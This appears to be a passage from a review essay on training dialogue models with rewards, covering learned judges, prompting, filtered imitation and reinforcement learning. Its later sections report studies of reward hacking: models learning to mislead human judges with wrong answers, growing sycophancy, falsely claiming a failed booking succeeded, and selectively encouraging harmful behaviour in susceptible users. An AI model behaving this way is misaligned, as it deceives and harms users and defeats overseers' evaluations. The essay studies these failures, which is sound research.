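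Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, did not use that rule. Their judge takes a problem and an answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is a reference answer rather than the model's. That probability is the only reward for a well-formed answer. The table compares training with the largest judge tested on each task to imitation of the same reference answers and to RL that uses a program to check correctness.

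| Task | Imitation | RL with a correctness check | RL with a learned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 93.8% | 94.9% |
| Writing code that combines given numbers to reach a target | 44.9% | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Working out a chemical formula from a written structure | 94.5% | 67.9% | 81.6% |

The reference answers contain no working, so a model trained to imitate them learns to state the product of two numbers without working it out, which is very hard. The RL model writes out its reasoning first. The judge never sees this reasoning, so the model can use any reasoning that leads to convincing answers. This freedom probably accounts for much of the RL model's advantage on the first two tasks. Imitation did better on the third task, which seems to need less explicit reasoning. The runs with a learned judge also lasted longer than those with a correctness check.

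Bou and colleagues then tested a task without a correct answer, writing the abstract of a medical grant proposal from its title. Biomedical researchers saw a real abstract beside a generated one and tried to identify the generated one. They mistook the trained model's abstract for the real one 55% of the time, compared with 44% before training and 21% to 37% for three leading commercial models. Five language models judging the trained model's abstracts made the same mistake 35% of the time. The judge had learned much about what such abstracts look like, but an abstract can be convincing without describing research worth funding.

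### Predicting the next thing a person says

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) applied private reasoning to dialogue in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 76,000 examples to produce the next line of everyday conversations. This is not strictly IRL, because they set the rewards themselves, but it tests two ways of turning human dialogue into a reward.

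In one, a language model judged how closely a reply matched the meaning and information of the person's actual reply. In the other, the model wrote thoughts first, and its reward was the log-probability it then gave to the person's actual words, so the thoughts earned reward only if they helped predict those words. For comparison, the researchers trained a model by ordinary imitation. Two people then compared each model's replies with the real ones in 100 conversations, without knowing which was which.

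| Training | Average log-probability of the real reply | Preferred to the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Imitation | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Prediction with private thoughts | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score with private thoughts | −10.2 | 0% |

The models trained on the judge's score never won a comparison. Their scores rose throughout training while their replies became long, repetitive and excessively polite. The judge was a small model and, like PARED's first discriminator, stayed fixed as the models it scored changed. Gandhi and colleagues found that a much stronger judge was harder to exploit, but they could not afford to train with it.

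Private thoughts helped when the model was rewarded for prediction. In one conversation where a child tells its mother about an illness, the imitator suggests that the child perhaps go to the doctor, while the model with private thoughts offers to call the doctor and stay at home. Working out what a mother would want seems to have improved the prediction, as Andreas's account of language models would suggest. The better log-probability is stronger evidence than the human test, where the lead of 2.5 percentage points over imitation is too small to be reliable with 100 conversations.

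The human test measured whether a reply was natural and appropriate, not whether the conversation achieved anything. None of these recent experiments inferred a reward from people's conversations, trained an agent on it and had people talk with that agent for several turns. They show that rewards derived from examples can improve single answers and reasoning, but not whether an agent that infers people's goals converses better than one that copies their words.

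## Could prompting, planning or filtered imitation do the same job?

Training a model with RL on thousands of conversations is expensive. A developer might get the same skill by changing how the prompt presents the conversation, by making the model plan before it speaks, or by training it to copy only conversations that went well.

### Speaking through a tool

Many language models can use tools. The model writes a request, such as a web search, a program returns the result, and the model continues reasoning until the task is done. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, set up conversation as tool use. The model spoke by calling a tool named "interact", which returned the other speaker's reply. The model's earlier private reasoning also stayed in its context, whereas the ordinary chat format dropped it after each reply.

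They trained no models. Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash held 15,678 conversations with simulated partners, some in the tool format and some as ordinary chat with or without private reasoning. The table leaves out the chats without reasoning, which scored lower than the tool format on all four measures. The third column comes from another 2,613 ordinary chats in which Qwen kept its earlier reasoning.

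| Measure | Qwen, chat | Qwen, chat with kept reasoning | Qwen, tool | DeepSeek, chat | DeepSeek, tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social goals (0–10) | 8.19 | 8.01 | 8.66 | 8.09 | 8.41 |
| Emotional support (0–4) | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.90 | 1.72 | 1.92 |
| Donation to charity ($0–$2) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Buyer's bargaining margin | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

The bargaining margin is 0 at the midpoint between the two sides' target prices and 1 at the buyer's target. If the buyer hopes to pay $80 and the seller hopes for $100, raising the margin from 0.51 to 0.73 lowers the price from $84.90 to $82.70. Failed negotiations count as 0. Qwen still reached a deal in 91% of its negotiations, compared with 92% in ordinary chat. DeepSeek's two-cent gain in donations is no larger than the variation between repeats of the test.

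On its own, keeping the reasoning helped only with bargaining, so it does not explain the gains. The models' tactics explain more. On listings where both formats always led to a deal, buyers using the tool made opening offers that were lower by 3.7% of the listing price. They conceded more afterwards but still paid about 2% less. Through RL, Tabacof and Joglekar's larger sellers also learned to make ambitious opening offers.

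The donations have an even simpler explanation. With some simulated donors, the chat version mentioned an amount below $1 in its opening message and the tool version did not. These donors gave 21 cents more to Qwen and 16 cents more to DeepSeek in the tool format. Where neither version mentioned a small amount, the tool format did not increase donations. An instruction never to open with a small amount might have worked as well, but Chen and colleagues did not test one.

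The tool format also seems to have encouraged questions. In three emotional-support scenarios, models using it drew out new information with a specific question in 13 of 18 conversations, compared with 2 of 18 in ordinary chat with reasoning. Chen and colleagues picked these scenarios because the tool format had helped most there, so the difference is probably smaller elsewhere.

This evidence suggests that models don't need reward training on dialogue, because they already had skills that the chat format did not bring out. Those skills may still depend on RL, however. Developers teach models to use tools partly through RL, by rewarding them for finishing tasks that take many steps, and the tool format may bring out persistence that the models learned from that reward. In that case, Levine would be right that RL supplies goal-directed behaviour, but the RL would not have to involve conversation.

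Imitation is another possible explanation. Chat transcripts are full of agreeable assistants, while records of tool use show someone getting a job done, so the format may change whom the model imitates. Testing the same model in both formats before and after its tool-use RL would help separate these explanations. The study used only simulated partners, so it is unknown whether people would respond to the tool format in the same way.

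### Students against prompted agents

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had business students negotiate with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. They measured how the two sides divided the "pie", the value that a deal creates beyond what each side could get elsewhere. If a seller has another offer of $400 and the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere for $500, the pie is $100, and a price of $440 gives the buyer 60% of it.

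GPT-5 played the buyer against students in 68 sessions of a property sale negotiation and took 60.3% of the bargaining surplus on average. In about half the sessions, extra prompts had it track what the student seemed to want and set a goal and tactics for each round. These prompts made no significant difference, and GPT-5 beat the students with or without them. Unlike the RL agents of 2017, it did not drive people away, and about 92% of sessions ended in a deal.

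Students did better in a job negotiation with several terms, which they had just been coached for. They took 53.8% of the pie against GPT-5 using the planning prompts, but over 40 sessions this was not significantly different from an even split.

Planning prompts helped weaker models more. When two copies of the same model negotiated a job offer, Grok-3 achieved 85% of the maximum joint value without the prompts and 96% with them. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 75% to 86%, and GPT-5 from 96% to 97%. Pairs of students averaged 87%. The prompts also gave the models more to keep track of, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's calculation accuracy in negotiations with several terms fell from 80% to 57%.

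Bluffing didn't require further training either. Judge models estimated a lie rate of 34% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Grok-4. Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to take a slightly larger share.

A company that wants a competent negotiator may therefore need only a strong model and a prompt. But GPT-5 had already undergone a great deal of RL, so its success does not show that text prediction alone can produce such a negotiator.

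### Persuasion without finding out what the listener knows

We might expect a good persuader to work out what the listener believes and wants, then choose what to say accordingly. Psychologists call the understanding of other people's mental states theory of mind. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, persuades this way.

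In their game, a persuader tries to get a listener to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The listener doesn't know four of the nine facts about the proposals. Revealing two particular facts wins the listener over, but revealing everything makes the listener prefer a different proposal. The persuader can see what the listener knows and values in the "revealed" version, but has to ask in the "hidden" version.

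Guessing rarely works. Two of the nine facts are needed and two others spoil the attempt, so a persuader who reveals $n$ facts at random, with repeats allowed, succeeds with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^n\left[1 - 2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^n + \left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^n\right]$$

The factor in front is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracketed term is the chance that both useful facts then appear. The highest value is 7.5%, at $n = 6$. The table shows how often each persuader succeeded.

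| Listener | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that responds only to facts | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person playing an assigned role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own views | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

o3 could use information about the listener when it played against the program, but it failed to gather that information and act on it. It still succeeded against people. With role-players in the hidden version, it asked 0.4 questions per game about what they knew or valued, and revealed 4.4 facts. The same facts would have persuaded the program in only 2% of those games. Some people volunteered information, and some may have gone along with the persuader when they had nothing to lose. Rhetoric probably helped too. Human persuaders also succeeded far more often than their facts alone would have allowed.

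The failure against the program could reflect trouble planning several steps ahead or dealing with an unusually unhelpful partner, rather than a poor understanding of minds. The human results are less precise because each figure for o3 with human listeners rests on 18 to 43 games, and o3's leads in the hidden version are not statistically significant. Moore and colleagues also discarded around half of the games with people, mostly because the listener's opening choice did not match their stated or assigned values.

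A successful conversation is weak evidence of how the speaker succeeded. If piling up facts persuades people, rewarding a model for persuasion will reinforce that tactic. To teach the model to ask questions first, a designer would need listeners that piling up facts doesn't persuade, such as Moore and colleagues' program.

### Copying the best conversations

Filtered imitation sits between ordinary imitation and RL. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to copy GPT-4's conversations in invented social scenarios, using only those in which GPT-4 judged that the speaker had achieved its goal. They then had the trained model hold its own conversations and trained it again on the best ones.

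By GPT-4's ratings, the model's average goal score across all scenarios rose from 5.07 to 7.27 after it copied GPT-4, and to 7.62 after it copied its own successes, which equalled GPT-4's score. On the hardest scenarios, GPT-4 rated the model 5.71 and itself 5.89, but human raters saw a much wider gap, scoring them 4.29 and 5.25. Training had improved the model more by GPT-4's ratings than by human ratings. Yu and colleagues' RL agent later outscored a system trained in this way.

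Copying one's own successes is closely related to the policy gradient. If a conversation earns 1 when the filter keeps it and 0 when the filter drops it, the policy gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}[\text{kept}]\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

which is the imitation gradient on the kept conversations, multiplied by the share kept. Filtered imitation therefore still needs a reward, and a judge that recognises good conversations better than the model produces them. It does without the active correction of failures and the credit for individual replies that fuller RL methods provide.

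Another early method, *Dialogue Action Tokens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), added a small planner to Llama-2-7B-chat without changing the language model itself. Before each reply, the planner takes the model's internal summary of the conversation and produces 64 numbers. A fixed conversion turns these into two artificial tokens, which go in front of the conversation and influence what the model writes. The planner first learned to leave the model's behaviour unchanged, then learned by offline RL from 10,000 short simulated conversations.

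The model's overall social score rose from 3.24 to 3.59, while GPT-4 scored 3.53. The margins of error are about ±0.13, so the lead over GPT-4 is not reliable, and a model assigned all the scores. RL did not change the language model, so it could not damage the model's English as it had in several earlier systems. The method still depends on RL, but only to choose a direction. If two extra tokens were enough to produce the better replies, Llama must already have been able to write them.

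### Does RL create abilities or bring them out?

The technical-support example shows why this question is hard to answer. Combining the friendly and technical styles worked 72% of the time, against 27% and 32% for the two styles alone. Suppose a model combines them in 2% of its calls and splits the rest evenly between the two single styles. If it repeatedly takes new calls and learns to copy the successful ones, the combination makes up 62% of calls after five rounds and 99% after ten. This would look like a new skill to the company, although the model already combined the styles in some calls before the training.

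Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for such hidden abilities with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

so a model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. On mathematics, programming and visual problems, RL-trained models were ahead on the first attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the models they started from overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

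Yue and colleagues conclude that RL made good solutions more frequent but added no new ones, and that it made some rare solutions rarer. Imitating a stronger model did add new patterns of reasoning. This agrees with Dalmiere and colleagues' persuasion study, where imitation produced nearly all the gain.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after RL, since the untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. A longer run of 2,000 steps in the same study raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, so longer training modestly improved reasoning. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites other work in which long RL runs produced behaviour that extensive sampling had not found, and notes that pass@k does not show which strategies a model used.

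*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai, Levine and colleagues, 2025) tested instead whether a skill survives a change of rules. In one game, a model had to combine four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while imitation lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, models trained on compass directions had to use "left" and "right" in the test. RL raised the accuracy of each step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while imitation lowered it to 1.3%. All the RL runs had to begin with some imitation to keep the output in a usable format.

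The collapse of imitation may be due more to the examples than to the method. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of it to training instructions that never varied. With varied instructions and worked reasoning, imitation matched or beat RL on the benchmarks tested. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that studies favouring RL differ in training length and in whether the examples include long reasoning.

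In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied how often a model showed the desired behaviour before RL. When the reward was all or nothing, this starting frequency largely determined the outcome. A model that produced a film quotation 3.5% of the time learned to produce it 99.9% of the time, one that started at 0.5% reached 10%, and one that never produced it learned nothing.

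On one competition mathematics problem, RL raised a model's success rate from 3.9% to 10.2% when only the right answer earned a reward, and to 92.2% when a judge also gave credit for intermediate steps. Clay and colleagues present this as evidence that RL can teach new behaviour, but the model could already solve the problem occasionally. At a 3.9% success rate, it would have about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. When the researchers first trained the model never to reach the answer, RL did not restore it even with credit for intermediate steps, although the model did relearn some of the steps.

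Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the answer to this dispute depends on the starting model. If the model sometimes produces a whole solution, RL can make it do so more often. If it lacks the necessary skills, or has them but cannot combine them, it needs different help.

### How much carries over to conversation

In mathematics, one can generate 256 solutions and keep one that passes a check, but a customer with a broken printer will not repeat a support conversation until an attempt works. Raising a support agent's success rate from 2% to 90% would therefore make it useful, even if RL only amplified an ability the model already had. Whether RL created the ability or amplified it matters less to the user than to the developer, who has to choose a starting model.

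Longer conversations make the developer's problem harder. Suppose a sale depends on five good replies, and the model has a 30% chance of giving each one. All five would occur in about one in 400 conversations. With Tabacof and Joglekar's 128 conversations per training step, that is one complete success about every three steps. If the sale required ten good replies, success would occur about once in 170,000 conversations, over twelve times as many as their whole run used. A reward for partial progress could help, but Clay and colleagues' judge had a list of the steps in a correct solution, and nobody has such a list for calming an angry customer. Their experiments also didn't include dialogue with people.

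The closest evidence comes from a task that required repeated searches. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained copies of one model by imitation and by RL on the same 200 questions. The hardest test questions needed two searches, the second of which depended on the result of the first, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The starting model correctly answered 77 of 100 such questions at least once in 64 attempts each, compared with 81 for the RL-trained version and 73 for the imitation-trained version.

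This is the opposite of Yue and colleagues' result, but the numbers are small. RL gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The evidence for an advantage over imitation is stronger, since the RL version solved nine questions that the imitator missed, while the imitator solved one that the RL version missed. But the imitator learned from search records that the researchers had built from annotations, and better demonstrations might have helped it more. Unlike a person, the search tool also gave the same answer to the same query every time.

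### A comparison that would isolate the reward

No study has yet run all of these methods on dialogue under equal conditions. A fair test would start from one model, let each trained version hold the same number of conversations with the same partners, and use the same judge to score them.

| Version | What it learns from |
|---|---|
| Prompted | Nothing, but it gets the best available instructions, planning prompts and tool format |
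| Filtered imitation | Its own highest-scoring conversations |
| RL | All its own conversations and their scores |
| RL with shuffled scores | All its own conversations, with the scores reassigned at random |

Comparing RL with filtered imitation would show what a model gains from its failures and from finer credit assignment. RL can change a model even when the reward carries no information, so it must also outperform the version with shuffled scores to show that the content of the reward mattered. Clay and colleagues found that random rewards improved one model's mathematics when all the training prompts were mathematical, apparently by reinforcing answers it already favoured.

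The experiment should also test the trained versions in the tool format, in case RL only teaches behavior that the format already brings out. The whole experiment should be run twice, once starting from a finished assistant and once from a model trained only by text prediction and imitation, because the finished assistant's earlier RL could explain the prompted version's success.

People would have to take part in the final test. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 55% requires about 1,600 conversations per version. If each lasted ten minutes, these would cost about $4,000 per version at the rate Suh and colleagues paid their participants, far less than training with real people. Each kind of training would also need several runs, because two runs of the same method can produce models that differ by more than five percentage points.

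## What goes wrong when conversation is optimised for a reward?

Every training method that learns from results depends on a score, and a system can raise its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Levine's tutor would earn its reward from exam scores. Suppose a company trains such a tutor on students' ratings instead, because exam results take months to arrive. The tutor can respond to a mistake with a helpful question, or praise the attempt and supply the answer. It can also tell the student that they have mastered the topic. The figures below are invented.

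| What the tutor does | Average rating (1–5) | Later exam questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a question | 4.0 | 70% |
| Praises and supplies the answer | 4.6 | 50% |
| Does the same and says the student has mastered the topic | 4.8 | 45% |

Training on ratings favours the third reply, which prepares students worst for the exam. Students enjoy the second reply more than the first, but the third also changes what they believe about the lesson they are rating. A program that checks a proof applies the same test whatever the model writes, whereas a listener's judgement depends partly on what the model has just said. The model can therefore get a higher reward either by doing a better job or by changing the listener's mind.

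Some failures are easy to spot, such as when the 2017 bargaining agents drifted away from human language, or when assistants pleased a simulated user but real people saw no improvement. A model that has learned to mislead people is harder to spot, because people think its answers have improved.

### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this with human judges. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Judges had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and student programmers had ten minutes to check each one and could run their own tests. Judges earned more when they decided correctly.

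The question-answering model was trained using one of two reward models. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on public votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two chatbots' replies. Programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

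| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RL | Wrong answers approved after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, public votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RL, the answers were hardly more accurate. The judges spent slightly longer on the RL-trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become lazier. The question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and stopped contradicting itself. The incorrect programs became harder to read, but they often passed every test the judges wrote.

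Wen and colleagues largely solved the problem by changing the reward to actual correctness. The models then gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled judges far less often. But this reward requires someone to know the right answer, and the tutor's company doesn't know how much a student has learned until the exam.

*RLHS* (2025) provides that information earlier. Before rating a piece of advice, evaluators see a simulation of what happens to someone who follows it. In simulations of three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, training on these ratings served users better than training on immediate ratings, and users remained satisfied. A person rating the tutor would see a simulated exam result. The simulation must predict the effects of teaching accurately, because if it overestimates how much students learn from praise, the tutor will learn to praise them.

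### Agreeing with the user's mistakes

Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when RLHF increases it. With a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results, as in Korbak and colleagues' formula. Let $p$ be the original chance of agreeing with a user's mistake. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over replies that agree and $m_0$ the average over replies that correct the user. The new chance of agreeing is

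$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

so agreement rises whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Suppose a model agrees with a mistake 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing reply half a point higher than every correction. With $\beta = 1$, agreement rises to 29%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it rises to 40%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ to 97%. A stronger drift penalty limits the damage but also limits whatever good the reward would do.

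Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common, and picking from more replies increased it further. On the other questions, the same procedure made agreement less common.

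They also derive a more precise remedy, which subtracts

$$\lambda = \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

from the reward of any reply that agrees with a mistake, provided $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. In the example $\lambda$ is 0.5, which cancels the reward model's bias and keeps agreement at 20%. They prove that this changes the RLHF policy as little as possible while preventing agreement from rising. They did not train a model this way, although earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar penalty when choosing among replies. In practice, the penalty requires a detector that can recognise both the user's mistake and an implicit endorsement of it, and a model may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

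Raters may favour agreement because it seems kind or because they share the mistake in the prompt. Shapira and colleagues therefore suspect that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. They have not tested this, but thumbs-up buttons do collect ratings from the person who wrote the prompt.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

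The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The tutor example shows how this can happen. Suppose the company can now use exam results, and rewards each kind of reply with its average rating plus 4 times the share of exam questions the student gets right. Asking a question earns 4.0 + 2.8 = 6.8, and the other two replies earn 6.6 each. The company then adds thumbs-up data, which closely follow the ratings and are worth another half a point per star. Asking now earns 8.8, supplying the answer 8.9, and telling the student they have mastered the topic 9.0. The best policy has changed, even though the reward for exam results is the same. Using several rewards, as Fliggy's hotel negotiator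 did, is therefore a protection only if their relative weights are right.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company released the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release. This is the company's own account, not a controlled experiment, so we can't tell from it how much the thumbs-up reward contributed.

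In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough, because flattery could also score well on long-term satisfaction if a developer measures it by whether users come back. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, reports on an experiment with 2,405 people that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. After one conversation with a flattering chatbot, people were more certain that they were in the right in a conflict and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

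In the same research, 11 models endorsed users' behaviour 49 percentage points more often than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time.

Sycophancy persisted after OpenAI withdrew the update. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), another model rated conversations with GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 across 30 tasks. The ratings, pooled across both models, showed sycophancy on average. Evidence on whether newer models are improving is mixed. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that a Stanford review found almost half of the known weaknesses it examined in language models had disappeared, but the tendency to agree with users had grown. Anthropic reports much less sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Penalising agreement could have the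 same side effect if it also discouraged models from agreeing with users who are right.

### Manipulating only the users who respond to it

A model can also learn to treat some users differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in conversations of one or two exchanges. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the tests.

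In one setting, the user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see the failure. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In a third, modelled on therapy, users want approval for harmful behaviour such as drug abuse or violence, and the model learned to give it.

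Few real users would reward such a therapist, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users susceptible. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

This follows from maximising an average. Suppose 70% of ordinary users approve of a warning and 10% approve of encouragement, while for the susceptible 2% the figures are 30% and 90%. Warning everyone gets 69.2% approval and encouraging everyone gets 11.6%. Warning the ordinary users and encouraging the susceptible ones gets 70.4%. A developer who saw only the average would see only a small improvement.

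Standard tests didn't reveal the problem. A model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Private reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either. When the researchers let a model trained with 10% susceptible users reason before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's test scores. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

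A judge who knew that the user wanted a ticket, and could check whether one had been issued, would have no reason to reward either tactic. But knowing the user's aim isn't always enough. Suh and colleagues' judges knew it and still gave higher scores to an assistant that people did not prefer.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users in their experiments and wrote the instructions that made some of these users susceptible. The results therefore show that training can find and exploit susceptible users if they exist, but not how many there are. The experiments also couldn't show whether longer conversations make manipulation worse, because training over as many as ten steps was too unstable.

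### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Reward hacking doesn't require full RL. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used a form of filtered imitation. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 people, chose between the texts in each pair, and each model was trained on the winners. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

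The table shows how often GPT-4o found each fault before and after training with the audience's comments.

| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouraging harm on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
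| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, most by small absolute amounts. El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, but in the detailed results these figures come from different training runs. The run with the 6.3% sales gain increased misrepresentation by 5.7%.

People also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons with the original model's. Misrepresentation had risen by only 0.3 percentage points, far too little to explain that preference. The false claims here look more like a by-product of training than the reason people preferred the pitches.

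Hackenburg and colleagues found something similar in real political conversations. Selecting replies with a reward model reduced the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The share was 12.5 points lower for the more persuasive of the two GPT-4o versions than for the other. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

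Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling the largest Llama model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. Persuasion increased with the number of claims, and once the researchers accounted for that number, inaccurate claims gave no extra advantage. A reward based on opinion change seems to favour making many claims, but not false ones in particular. A penalty for false claims might therefore reduce persuasiveness only slightly, but the researchers did not train a model with one.

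### What imitation copies

Imitation has similar faults, because people flatter one another and make mistakes. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, imitation raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points, but it does less well on sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) after each stage of training. The table shows the average results across the three models, with higher numbers meaning more sycophancy.

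| Test | Text prediction | After imitation | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Validates the user or avoids direct criticism and advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

After imitation, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy it would have after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory, in which a reward can increase or decrease agreement and has little effect on a model that already agrees nearly every time. It also shows a limit of their penalty, which stops agreement from rising above its starting level but does not lower a starting level that is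 already too high.

The study doesn't rule out RL as a cause. All three models learned preferences through DPO or a closely related method, without a separate reward model or thumbs-up data from users. In OLMo 3, the largest single increase on the opinion test after text-prediction training, 11.7 points, came from a final stage of RL on tasks with checkable answers.

Much of the imitation data came from commercial models that had already had preference training, so these small models may have copied sycophancy that RL had strengthened elsewhere rather than ordinary human flattery. A developer who trains a model to imitate another company's chatbot can inherit the effects of that chatbot's reward without using a reward in their own training.
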